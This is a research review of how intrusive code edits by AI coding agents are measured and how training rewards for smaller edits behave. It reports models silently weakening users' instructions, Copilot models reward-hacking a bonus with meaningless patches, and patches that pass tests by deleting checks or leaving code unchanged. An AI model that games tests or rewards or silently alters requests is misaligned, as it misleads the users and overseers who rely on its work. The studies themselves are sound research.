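In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how well people's tasks turn out. It noted that products can reduce the damage by checking each edit and using tools made for specific document types. In the experiment, no one looked at the document between steps.

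Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 released 16 months apart, and the final benchmark score rose from 14.7% for the older model to 71.5% for the newer one. Newer models would probably lose less than 25%, but they could make fewer mistakes and still not follow the owner's wishes.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms or writing a staff policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the user's instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%. Most of these requests were for new text, so the figures don't show how often the models would alter an existing document. A changed payment term is the kind of edit that matters most in a contract, and it may be only one word long.

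## Which measures agree with human judgments of intrusiveness

The size of an edit may not match how intrusive people find it. Researchers can test this by asking people about particular edits and comparing their answers with the scores each measure gives. Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind for code.

### Developers' choices between pairs of patches

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared the same 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same faulty function and passed all of its tests. The researchers hid the scores and model names, and balanced which patch came first. For each pair, the developers chose the patch that was easier to review and understand, then the one that preserved the original implementation more faithfully.

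The researchers took the majority's choice as the human preference and checked how often it matched excess token distance (how much larger a repair is than the known fix) and added cognitive complexity (extra branches, loops and nesting). The last row of the table shows agreement between pairs of developers, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Comparison | Easier to review | More faithful to the original |
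|---|---|---|
| Excess token distance and the majority | 94.8% (kappa 0.897) | 96.9% (kappa 0.939) |
| Added cognitive complexity and the majority | 72.7% (kappa 0.455) | 69.2% (kappa 0.386) |
| Two developers | 84.0% (kappa 0.690) | 92.3% (kappa 0.850) |

The 72.7% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.455 because tossing a coin would match the majority about half the time. All three developers agreed on ease of review for 77 pairs and on faithfulness for 89.

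Token distance can match the majority more often than the developers matched one another because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual answers. Suppose each developer had a 91% chance of picking the patch that most developers would prefer. Two of them would then agree about 84% of the time, but a majority of three would pick the preferred patch about 98% of the time.

Cognitive complexity did worse even though the researchers left out every pair of patches with the same complexity. Such ties are easy to produce. Among the four patches to `total`, the minimal fix, the hidden change and the rename all add no complexity, so this measure can't rank them against each other.

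Both patches in a pair repair the same function, so the study is good evidence that token distance can rank repairs of the same code. It doesn't test whether subtracting the size of the known fix makes edits to different functions comparable, or how large the excess must be before reviewers object.

### How far the result reaches

The functions were short enough for a developer to easily read both versions in full. In a large project, a reviewer also has to find the code that depends on what changed and work out what else might break. The number of changed tokens may be a poorer guide to that work.

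The percentages leave out pairs that the majority called a tie and pairs with no majority. These probably include many of the closest calls, so agreement might be lower for patches of similar size. In the remaining pairs, the majority disagreed with token distance at most five times on ease of review and at most three times on faithfulness, which is too few to show what kinds of patch it ranks wrongly.

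The developers were volunteers from outside the research group, but they knew the researchers personally and may share their preference for small patches. The scores were hidden from them, so they could not copy the measure. Three people are too few to show how much developers in general would disagree.

The high agreement on faithfulness is not very surprising, because someone who has never worked on a function can judge faithfulness mainly by how much of the old code remains, which is close to what token distance measures. A maintainer might care more about one familiar name than about ten lines of routine checks.

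The researchers also didn't ask about unrequested behaviour. If the developers had compared the hidden change to `total` with the rename, most would probably have found the hidden change easier to review and closer to the original. The hidden change also has the smaller token distance, so the measure would match their judgment and this would count as a success in the study, even though the function now miscounts refunds.

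This comparison did not include line counts or DiffSitter's tree-based counts. They ranked another set of short repairs in nearly the same order as token distance did, so they would probably have matched the developers' judgments fairly well too. There is less reason to expect this of measures that count a moved block as one operation.

### Unneeded code in whole repositories

Goel and colleagues looked for similar evidence on patches to real projects. Their measure, necessity precision, flags a unit of code as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. They had no human judgments to compare with these flags, so they used the developer's patch as a stand-in. A unit counted as *outside the patch* if it was outside every function the developer had touched. Of the agents' 14,591 code units, 2,607 (about 18%) were outside the patch.

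The flag predicted which units were outside the developer's patch with an AUROC of 0.718. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of two percentages, here the 62% of units outside the patch that were marked and the roughly 82% of other units that were correctly left unmarked. Unit size had an AUROC of 0.478, slightly worse than guessing, so large units were no more likely than small ones to be outside the patch.

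Comparing single units is a little unfair to size measures, because people normally use them to score whole patches. For whole patches, the share of unneeded lines had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the share of code outside the developer's functions. The correlation was 0.21 for edit distance and 0.25 for the number of changed lines relative to the developer's patch. The flag still did better, but none of the correlations is strong.

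Code outside the functions that the developer changed is also only a proxy for code that a reviewer would reject. An agent may put a sound fix in a different function or add a useful helper. The proxy misses unwanted code inside the changed functions, which contained 57% of the flagged units. These units added unrequested behaviour or redundant checks. The proxy would not distinguish the four `total` patches, because they all edit the same function.

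The flag and the proxy may also agree partly because both depend on the developer's patch. The benchmark's tests check the behaviour the developer fixed. Code elsewhere is less likely to affect those tests, so it is more likely to count as unneeded, even if a reviewer would want to keep it.

Goel and colleagues had planned to test directly whether their measure matches people's judgments of what to remove. Before the main experiments, they predicted that it would do so better than edit distance, by at least 0.1 in AUROC. They prepared 80 code units, half of them flagged as unneeded, for annotators to label as required, over-editing or unsure. The annotators would see the issue and the whole patch, but not the flag or the model's name. As of late November 2026, the units had no human labels.

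Two language models labelled the 80 units and agreed on 72 of them, but their kappa was only 0.63. With 90% agreement, a kappa that low means that each model gave a single label to nearly three-quarters of the units or more. The measure flagged exactly half the units, so each model's labels must differ from the flags on at least a fifth of them. People may well disagree with the flags too.

Even the planned human labels could be influenced by the models, because the authors intend to do the labelling themselves by approving or overriding the models' suggestions. They plan to report how often they override a suggestion, and to use 200 units and a third annotator if the first results are unclear.

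### Size and review time

If larger patches take more work to review, their reviews might take longer. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied reviewing at Google through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 responses and the records of 9 million changes. According to Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, reviewers dealt with small changes within an hour and larger ones within five hours.

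This fits the idea that larger changes are more work, but it measures elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing. A reviewer who receives a large change in the morning may leave it until the afternoon.

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) examined more than 800,000 GitHub pull requests and found no relation between their size and how long they took to merge. That time includes waiting for automated checks, busy maintainers and the author's replies, so an extra half-hour of reading could easily go undetected.

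Neither result separates needed changes from unneeded ones. A large new feature usually takes longer to review than a typo fix, even if every line of the feature is necessary. To test a measure of over-editing, researchers would have to compare review times for patches that carry out the same request.

### What maintainers objected to

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of agents' passing patches. Four active maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

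The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR adjusted its results for the maintainers' inconsistency. This inconsistency also means that even a very good measure will often fail to predict an individual verdict.

Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Poor quality included both verbose code and departures from the project's standards, so the results don't show how many patches the maintainers found too large. METR had also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and had removed leftover debugging files, so the verdicts don't reflect some of the clutter that a size measure would count.

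METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. GPT-5 also over-edited heavily in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The two results are consistent, but one model is not enough to show that the size of its edits caused the complaints about its code. The maintainers recorded how long each review took, so comparing those times with patch size would be a useful next step.

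### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Public pull requests offer far more data, but less of it is about intrusiveness. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects had merged 71% of them, and the unmerged ones tended to be slightly larger. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would have more changed lines about 59% of the time, touch more files about 55% of the time, and fail more automated checks about 62% of the time.

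Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study in which every agent was less likely to succeed with larger changes. But a project may reject a large patch for a fault rather than for its size, since a larger patch has more places to go wrong. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) grouped rejected fixes by the reason for rejection and found that those with technical problems changed the most code.

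Reviewers rarely complain explicitly about size. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 545 rejected pull requests by agents and 109 by people. Size was the main reason for rejecting 8 of the agents' pull requests, 7 of them by Claude Code, and none of the people's. Nobody gave a reason for rejecting 69% of the agents' pull requests, and size was the main reason for about 5% of the rest.

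*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that excess complexity was the reason for one of 92 rejections (about 1%). Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejections and found that 36% followed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't work. Another 31% came from workflow problems, such as duplicates and inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason.

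These figures could understate how much size matters, because maintainers may skip a huge pull request without leaving a comment for researchers to count. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample of 600 rejections, the largest group, 38%, had received no meaningful attention from a person. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging.

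The categories can also mix complaints about size with complaints about scope. One maintainer in that sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The researchers gave this as an example of an "unwanted feature", a category that also covered features the project had no use for. Splitting the pull request would address the complaint about size, but not an objection to the feature itself.

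Review comments give more detail than merge decisions. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorted 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. About 39% concerned correct behaviour, logic or features, and 10% concerned style. Another 10% were about undoing or abandoning changes. Some of these may have been responses to over-editing, but a reviewer can also ask an agent to undo a change because it has a bug.

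Reviewers may also object to something missing from the patch. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, and the true share is probably higher because the method missed many references. In one case, a reviewer suggested that new documentation should feature an existing function from a file the agent hadn't touched. A reviewer might also point out that an agent has written a new helper when the project already has one. A token count would include the new helper but wouldn't show that it was a duplicate.

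Whether a project merged a pull request is therefore poor evidence of how intrusive people found the change. A better test would use review comments that object to particular changes, with separate labels for size, quality and scope.

### Edit counts and effort in translation

Machine translation researchers have studied a similar question for much longer. Translators often correct a machine's output instead of translating from scratch, and their employers want to know how much work this takes. Counting the corrections is an easy way to estimate it.

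In 2006, Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced the *translation edit rate*, or TER:

```
TER = edits / average number of words in the reference translations
```

In TER, an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. TER can penalise a good translation for differing from the reference, just as a comparison with a developer's patch can penalise a valid alternative fix. The *human-targeted* version, HTER, avoids much of this problem by having a person correct the machine's output with as few changes as possible and using the corrected version as the reference. Snover and colleagues found that HTER agreed with people's ratings of translation quality better than BLEU did.

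Quality differs from editing effort, though. The translation researcher Hans Krings distinguished the physical work of making corrections from the time they take and the thought they require. HTER directly measures only the physical work. Sentences that need more corrections generally take longer to edit, but this is much less reliable for individual sentences because some short corrections take a lot of thought.

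Suppose a shop's policy should say "Customers may not return opened items within 30 days", and a machine translation leaves out "not". The correction is one edit in a nine-word sentence, for an HTER of about 0.11. Suppose a different policy should say "Customers may return opened items within 30 days", and the translation puts "within 30 days" before "opened items". Moving the phrase is also one edit, for an HTER of about 0.13. An editor could fix the word order almost without thinking, but would have to compare the translation with the original to find the missing "not".

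In 2012, Maarit Koponen studied sentences where the number of edits did not match people's ratings of effort. Sentence length was one factor, since a long sentence could seem like a lot of work even if it needed few changes. Something similar probably happens in code review, where a one-token change inside a complicated function can take longer to check than twenty new lines of simple logging.

The comparison with code is inexact because translators make the edits that HTER counts, while code reviewers mostly read edits an agent has made. A closer equivalent would be to have a maintainer correct an agent's patch, then count what the maintainer undoes. Some data of this kind exists in Peralta and colleagues' sample, where reviewers added their own corrections to 28 of 364 pull requests before merging them. But reviewers' commits and comments commonly dealt with missing tests, configuration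 and project conventions, so researchers would need to separate those corrections from the removal of unneeded code.

### Measures and the three senses of intrusiveness

The table below compares the measures with the three complaints about intrusive edits. "Tested" means people judged the edits for that complaint. "By proxy" means the evidence comes from a related quantity, from a language model's labels, or from people judging something else.

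The evidence on whether token distance tracks unrequested behaviour is a weak association between a repair's excess token distance and GPT-5.5's labels for changed outputs or side effects.

The evidence for necessity precision comes from the proxy based on developers' functions and from the probes that compared the behaviour of agents' and developers' versions. Researchers have also checked behavioural comparisons by hand, as in the PatchDiff and SemaDiff studies. They judged whether a patch was correct or had changed behaviour, but did not ask the code's owners whether they minded the change.

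| Measure | Work to review | Unfamiliar code | Unrequested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess token distance | Tested, strong agreement | Tested, strong agreement | By proxy, weak link |
| Changed lines | By proxy | By proxy | Untested |
| Tree-based count from DiffSitter | By proxy | By proxy | Untested |
| Tree edit script with moves | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Added cognitive complexity | Tested, moderate agreement | Tested, moderate agreement | Untested |
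| Share of changed lines that were necessary | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Necessity precision | Untested | Untested | By proxy |
| Behavioural differences | Untested | Untested | By proxy |

A direct test of the last column could use the same design as the pair study. Researchers could show the owners of a piece of code two patches with the same token distance, only one of which changes behaviour that the request didn't mention, and ask which is more intrusive. They would also need to give some of the owners an input that reveals the change in behaviour, because owners who don't notice it can't object to it.

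## What happens when models are trained to make smaller edits

If developers tend to prefer the smaller of two working repairs, it makes sense to train models to produce smaller ones. Researchers have mostly done this by including edit size in the training reward. This has generally worked, but the details of the reward matter because a model can also keep its edits small by not doing what the user asked.

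### Training on correctness alone

The usual reward for code repair is 1 if a repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. *QiMeng-PRepair* used this reward with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

The researchers trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder (3 and 7 billion parameters) and tested them on planted bugs. The table shows how often a single attempt passed the tests, and how often it passed without changing more lines than the reference patch.

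| Model and language | Passed, before → after training | Passed with a small edit, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% |

The pass rate rose in every row, but more of the passing repairs were too large. For the 7B model on Verilog, 64% of passing repairs were small before training and 12% were small afterwards. For the 3B model on Python, that share fell from 63% to 43%, although the last column barely changed.

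The training tasks may have encouraged large edits. Each prompt described the problem the program should solve, so the model could write a new solution instead of finding the bug.

In one test, a function was supposed to round to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, but it rounded halves toward zero. The fix was to swap the calls to `floor` and `ceil`. The model trained only on correctness replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

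The habit of making larger edits also transferred to another language. After a model was trained on Python for correctness alone, its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its rate of small, correct repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

### Three rewards that include edit size

Zhu and colleagues subtract a repair's excess edit distance, e, from a small bonus for passing the tests:

```
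reward = 0.1 - e    if the repair passes
reward = -0.2       if it fails
```

Under this rule, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one. A working repair with GPT-5.4's average excess of 0.395 would therefore score below a failure. However, the model trained was Qwen3 4B, which is much smaller and had an average excess of only 0.089 before training, in a test with one bug per function. Probably few of its working repairs had an excess above 0.3.

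PRepair, the method in *QiMeng-PRepair*, never scores a working repair below a broken one. It penalises size only among repairs that pass, and only if a large enough share of the group passed:

```
reward = 1 - β × penalty    if the repair passes and the group is accurate enough
reward = 1                  if the repair passes but the group is not
reward = 0                  if the repair fails

penalty = S((edit cost - average edit cost) / standard deviation)
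```

The average and standard deviation cover only the group's passing repairs. The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and an edit of average size has a penalty of 0.5. The main results used a β of 0.05 and required 80% of the group to pass. This reward compares attempts with one another, so it does not need a reference patch.

A β of 0.05 can affect training even though it lowers a reward from 1 to 0.95 at most, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If every repair in the group passes, β cancels out and edit size alone determines which attempts training favours. If some repairs fail, the reward gap between passing and failing is so much larger than the size penalty that edit size has little effect.

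CROCODIL, the training method that Zhong and colleagues named their paper after, multiplies a score for edit size by a score for building and passing tests:

```
size       = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)
similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's size / developer's size)
execution  = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed
reward     = similarity × execution
```

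Here "builds" is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The old tests are the ones the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are the ones it failed. Each test term is the share of those tests that the function passes after the edit. The developer's size comes from the change the developer made to the original function, but the model edits another model's version of that function, so the developer's size is only an estimate of how much change the task needs.

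To compare the rewards, suppose a model attempts the change to `total` five times, producing the four patches and the original function unchanged. The tests include the one used so far and an older one that the original passes. The next table shows the result of each formula for these attempts.

| Result | Zhu and colleagues | PRepair | CROCODIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
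| Hidden change | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Rename | −0.10 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Rewrite | −0.55 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Unchanged function | −0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |

All three rewards rank the minimal fix first. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, the working rewrite scores below the unchanged function. CROCODIL ranks the unchanged function second, ahead of three patches that pass every test. This example exaggerates the effect, because the developer's edit is a single character and almost any addition is many times larger, but the effect can also occur with edits of ordinary size.

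### When leaving the code alone pays

The following figures are a derivation from CROCODIL's published formula, not measurements from training.

| Result | Similarity | Execution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit of the developer's size | 1 / 1.33 = 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct edit with twice the developer's size score | 1 / 1.66 = 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Unchanged code that builds and passes the old tests | Nearly 1 | 0.6 | Nearly 0.60 |

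A correct edit with more than about twice the developer's size score therefore earns less than making no edit. The size score multiplies changed characters by changed lines, so it doubles when each is about 41% larger. An edit that changes twice as many characters and twice as many lines as the developer's has about four times the size score and earns about 0.43.

The formula can also discourage a model from attempting a difficult task. Suppose an attempt scores 0.75 if it works and 0 if it doesn't build. The model would need to succeed more than 80% of the time for attempts to average more than a safe 0.6. An edit that builds but fails the new tests still gets some reward, which lowers this threshold. But before the researchers trained Olmo3 7B, only about 29% to 39% of its edits built, depending on which model had written the code.

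After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model became more willing to leave a function alone when it did not know how to complete the request. Their data partly support this. On the tasks where the trained model changed nothing, the untrained model passed an average of 6% to 17% of the tests, compared with 20% to 31% on the other tasks. Leaving the code alone may be better than breaking it, as long as the agent tells the user it didn't make the change.

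The reward for leaving a function unchanged was also usually below 0.6. In the evaluation, only 19% to 37% of the unchanged functions built, probably because other parts of the same pull request had changed the code around them. If training was similar, an unchanged function often received no reward.

Zhong and colleagues found that the model trained to make smaller edits was more likely to skip requests that seemed minor, and often failed to carry a requested rename through the code. In one task, a developer had renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, and the function needed the new name. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old name and broke an unrelated line.

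CROCODIL's formula does not single out renames, since the size of the developer's edit includes any renaming the task required. The model seems to have learned to edit less in general, even where that was inappropriate.

To check whether the smaller edits came only from worse work, Zhong and colleagues looked at tasks that both the trained and untrained models had solved. None of these solutions could be an unchanged function, because the researchers had already discarded tasks where the old function passed all the new tests. The trained model still made smaller edits than the untrained one, measured by the rescaled distance, to code from all five models.

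The raw character counts show that training shortened many successful edits, but by less than the overall figures suggest. On code written by Qwen3.5, the average edit fell by 44% over all tasks, from 413 to 233 characters. On the tasks that both versions solved, it fell by 20%, from 93 to 74. The reduction was 33% on GPT-OSS's code, but on Olmo3.1's code the average rose slightly, from 94 to 96.

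Training also raised the model's success rate on code written by other models, from 12.4% to 20.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5's code and from 16.9% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5's. In one task that only the trained model solved, it added only the requested case, while the untrained model also invented a type definition that did not compile. On Olmo3 7B's own code, success fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, though that comparison had only 79 tasks.

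A reward can also score inaction separately. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft trained a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If the reference answer contains no edit, the model earns 1 for suggesting nothing and 0 for suggesting anything. If the reference contains an edit but the model suggests nothing, a language model judges whether that was acceptable. This suits a tool that offers suggestions, since programmers often don't want one, but an agent with an explicit request has fewer good reasons to do nothing.

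### Faults the model has not seen

A model may learn to reverse the particular bugs in its training data instead of learning to edit sparingly. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 4,141 programs with planted bugs and evaluated it both on the same types of fault and on 20 new ones, such as swapping `break` with `continue`. They compared four methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the known minimal fix.
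- *Rejection-sampled fine-tuning* has the model write eight repairs for each program, then trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest.
- *Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses their reward for passing the tests with little excess.

| Method | Pass rate, seen faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on LiveCodeBench |
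|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| RL | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The SFT model had by far the smallest excess on new faults, but it failed to repair more than half of the programs. The excess is an average over passing repairs only, so it excludes those failures. It is slightly negative because 21.3% of the model's correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the known fix.

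The last column is the change in score on a general programming benchmark, where the untrained model scored 32.6%. SFT cut that score almost in half. RL was the only method that did not lower the score. RL also had the smallest excess of the three methods that still repaired most of the new faults.

In the main experiment, training programs had up to ten planted bugs. When the researchers repeated it with exactly one bug in every program, the untrained model passed 74.5% of the tasks with an excess of 0.089. The model trained with RL passed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024, so it solved about as many tasks with edits much closer in size to the known fix. The model trained with DPO had an even lower excess of 0.013, but it passed only 64.0%.

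In the main experiment, RL used 16 attempts per program, twice as many as the methods that sampled repairs. With eight attempts, the RL-trained model still passed 76.3% of the tasks with new faults and had an excess of 0.030, so RL's advantage over the other methods does not seem to come from the extra attempts.

The researchers also varied the reward:

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess | Added cognitive complexity |
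|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit distance and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit distance | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The reward based only on edit size did surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the tasks, because a correct repair of a planted bug is nearly always small. The same reward might work much less well on requests for new features.

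Including cognitive complexity in the reward backfired, producing more complex repairs than a reward for correctness alone. The researchers suggest that the measure is too coarse for this purpose, as small repairs often get the same score.

Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, worked nearly as well as training the whole model. With a large enough set, the pass rate was 79.7% and the excess was 0.051. Zhu and colleagues conclude that editing sparingly is more a preference than a new skill, which also fits their finding that a short instruction can shrink a model's edits.

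The training also reduced edit size on real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training data, though less so for the larger model. On bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from real projects, the 4B model's average edit fell from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and a 14B model's fell from 40.3 to 34.5. Their pass rates fell by only 0.4 percentage points each, but started at just 7.4% and 14.9%, so the results describe edits to a small number of the easier bugs.

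### PRepair's gains and costs

Adding the size penalty reversed the growth in edit size that *QiMeng-PRepair* had found with correctness-only training. For the 7B model on Verilog, the share of attempts that passed with an edit no larger than the reference rose to 68.1%, close to its overall pass rate of 68.7%. The two rates may be this close partly because the training and test bugs were similar, since language models had planted both in programs from the same collection. On Python, where people had written the test bugs, 81.6% of attempts passed with an edit no larger than the reference and 91.2% passed overall.

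The researchers also varied the two settings in the reward, using the 7B model on Python:

| Share of the group that must pass | β | Passed | Passed with a small edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| No size penalty | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |

The accuracy threshold was meant to stop the model from sacrificing correctness for small edits. But at a β of 0.05, removing it made almost no difference, probably because edit size already has little effect in a group with failures. Larger values of β lowered the pass rate even with a threshold. In these tests, a weak penalty was enough to get most of the benefit.

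The penalty seems to have made the 3B model's repairs less varied. On Python, its single-attempt pass rate rose from 53.8% to 79.1%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. With correctness-only training, that chance rose to 88.4%. An agent that can test several repairs and keep the best one would therefore gain less from extra attempts.

Small edits also made the model faster when it used *speculative decoding*, in which a program guesses the next few tokens by copying them from the faulty code and the model checks them all at once. The model accepts more of these guesses when it leaves more of the code unchanged. On Verilog, training with the size penalty raised the model's speed from 24.3 tokens per second to 28.2, while training for correctness alone lowered it to 15.9.

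### Teaching a model what to keep

Training on examples could still work, even though SFT collapsed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,535 pairs of faulty and fixed programs from exercises and programming contests. The fixes ranged from 1 to 119 changed lines and were much more varied than reversals of a fixed list of planted bugs.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in the fixed program the same weight. PAFT lines up the two versions and gives double weight to tokens that appear in both, so the model is penalised more for getting those wrong:

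```
loss = sum of (weight × -log(probability of the correct token)) / sum of weights
```

For the minimal fix to `total`, 27 of the 28 tokens would have a weight of 2 and the corrected comparison a weight of 1. PAFT also trains on the prompt and presents examples in order of increasing edit size.

The next table shows results for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on Defects4J. Edit size is the average number of characters changed in repairs that passed.

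| Method | Pass rate, one attempt | Average edit size |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Instruction to make the minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |

Each method solved a different set of bugs, so the edit sizes are not perfectly comparable. But PAFT also beat ordinary fine-tuning on both measures for two other models on the same benchmark. In one case, the fix was to change `break` to `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests, the ordinarily fine-tuned model fixed the bug but added an unneeded check for empty values, and the PAFT model changed only that word.

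Telling the model to make a minimal change raised its pass rate but did not make its edits smaller. Zhong and colleagues also found that strict guidelines did not consistently reduce Olmo3 7B's edits. Both models are small, and most of the models that responded well to such an instruction in Zhu and colleagues' tests were much larger.

Raising the weight of unchanged tokens from PAFT's usual 2 to 4 lowered its pass rate from 10.1% to 8.2% and increased the average edit from 80.7 characters to 106.9. In the `total` example, the corrected comparison would then account for only 1/109 of the weight on the fixed code, compared with 1/55 at the usual setting and 1/28 in ordinary fine-tuning, so training would do little to teach the model the correction.

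Yang and colleagues also checked whether people preferred the smaller edits. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science compared pairs of passing patches for 50 bugs and chose the more reasonable one. Character distance matched their choices fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.87 depending on the annotator, while the number of changed lines had a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.51.

Annotators were told to avoid unnecessary modifications. This favours measures of edit size in general, but doesn't explain why characters did better than lines. If the result holds more widely, a reward based on changed lines, such as PRepair's, may be a poorer guide to what people prefer than one based on characters or tokens.

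### Caps, target regions and bonuses

Other training methods limit or redirect the penalty for size. *BoostAPR* (2026) rewards a patch for applying cleanly and for each test it passes, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the patch's size up to a fixed maximum. If that maximum is smaller than the reward for passing the tests, a large working patch can still score higher than a failed one. But once the penalty reaches its maximum, making the patch larger doesn't lower its score any further.

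*AiXapply* (2026) uses the location of a mistake as well as its size. Its model merges a suggested change into a complete file, a task with a known correct result:

```
reward = max(0, 1 - α × errors in the patch - β × side effects)
```

The method treats side effects, which are errors outside the region that was supposed to change, as more harmful than errors inside it. This directly discourages an agent from altering unrelated code, but it requires knowing in advance where the change belongs. That is realistic for merging a suggestion, but much less so for an open-ended request to fix a bug.

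Microsoft tried the opposite with its Copilot model, which can suggest several related edits at once. The reward encouraged this with a bonus for responses with two or more patches and a penalty for those with only one. The bonus applied only if a language model had rated the response's quality at 0.7 or higher out of 1.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that the models learned to earn the bonus by adding meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. Nine models trained with versions of the bonus had a median of 1.41 edits per response, compared with 1.33 for nine models trained without it. Their median acceptance rate on an offline benchmark was lower, at 30.7% compared with 34.4%. The models also differed in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the bonus. The researchers removed the bonus and let the language model that graded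 the responses judge how many edits were appropriate.

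## How each measure can be gamed

A patch *games* a measure if it gets a better score without carrying out the request any less intrusively. Nobody has to intend this, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Some cases are *observed*, meaning a repair tool or a trained model produced them. Others are *constructed* from how a score is calculated, so they show that a trick is possible but not that any model has used it. All the examples based on `total` are constructed.

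### Small patches that only satisfy the tests

Suppose an agent changes the condition in `total` to this:

```python
        if p < 1001:
```

The test's limit is 1000, so the function returns 1500 and passes. But with a limit of 2000, the function would still leave out a price of 1500. Counting tokens or lines cannot distinguish this patch from the minimal fix, because both replace one token, so the patch's excess distance is 0.

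Deleting a check can also produce a small token distance. If the test had used only the prices 500 and 1000, replacing `p < limit` with `True` would have passed. That edit has a token distance of 3, less than the hidden change's 4, although the function would no longer apply any limit.

Researchers saw many patches like this before language models could repair code, when repair tools generated large numbers of candidate patches and kept any that passed the tests. GenProg was one such tool, and its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg's 414 patches and found that only 110 gave the right output on the tests, and that the tool had correctly fixed just 2 of the bugs.

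Of those 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, or as inserting a statement that made the program stop or return early. Often the bug was a check that rejected valid input. One test covered that valid input, but none covered the input the check was supposed to reject, so a patch could pass the tests by removing the check. In libtiff, a library for image files, removing a check reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

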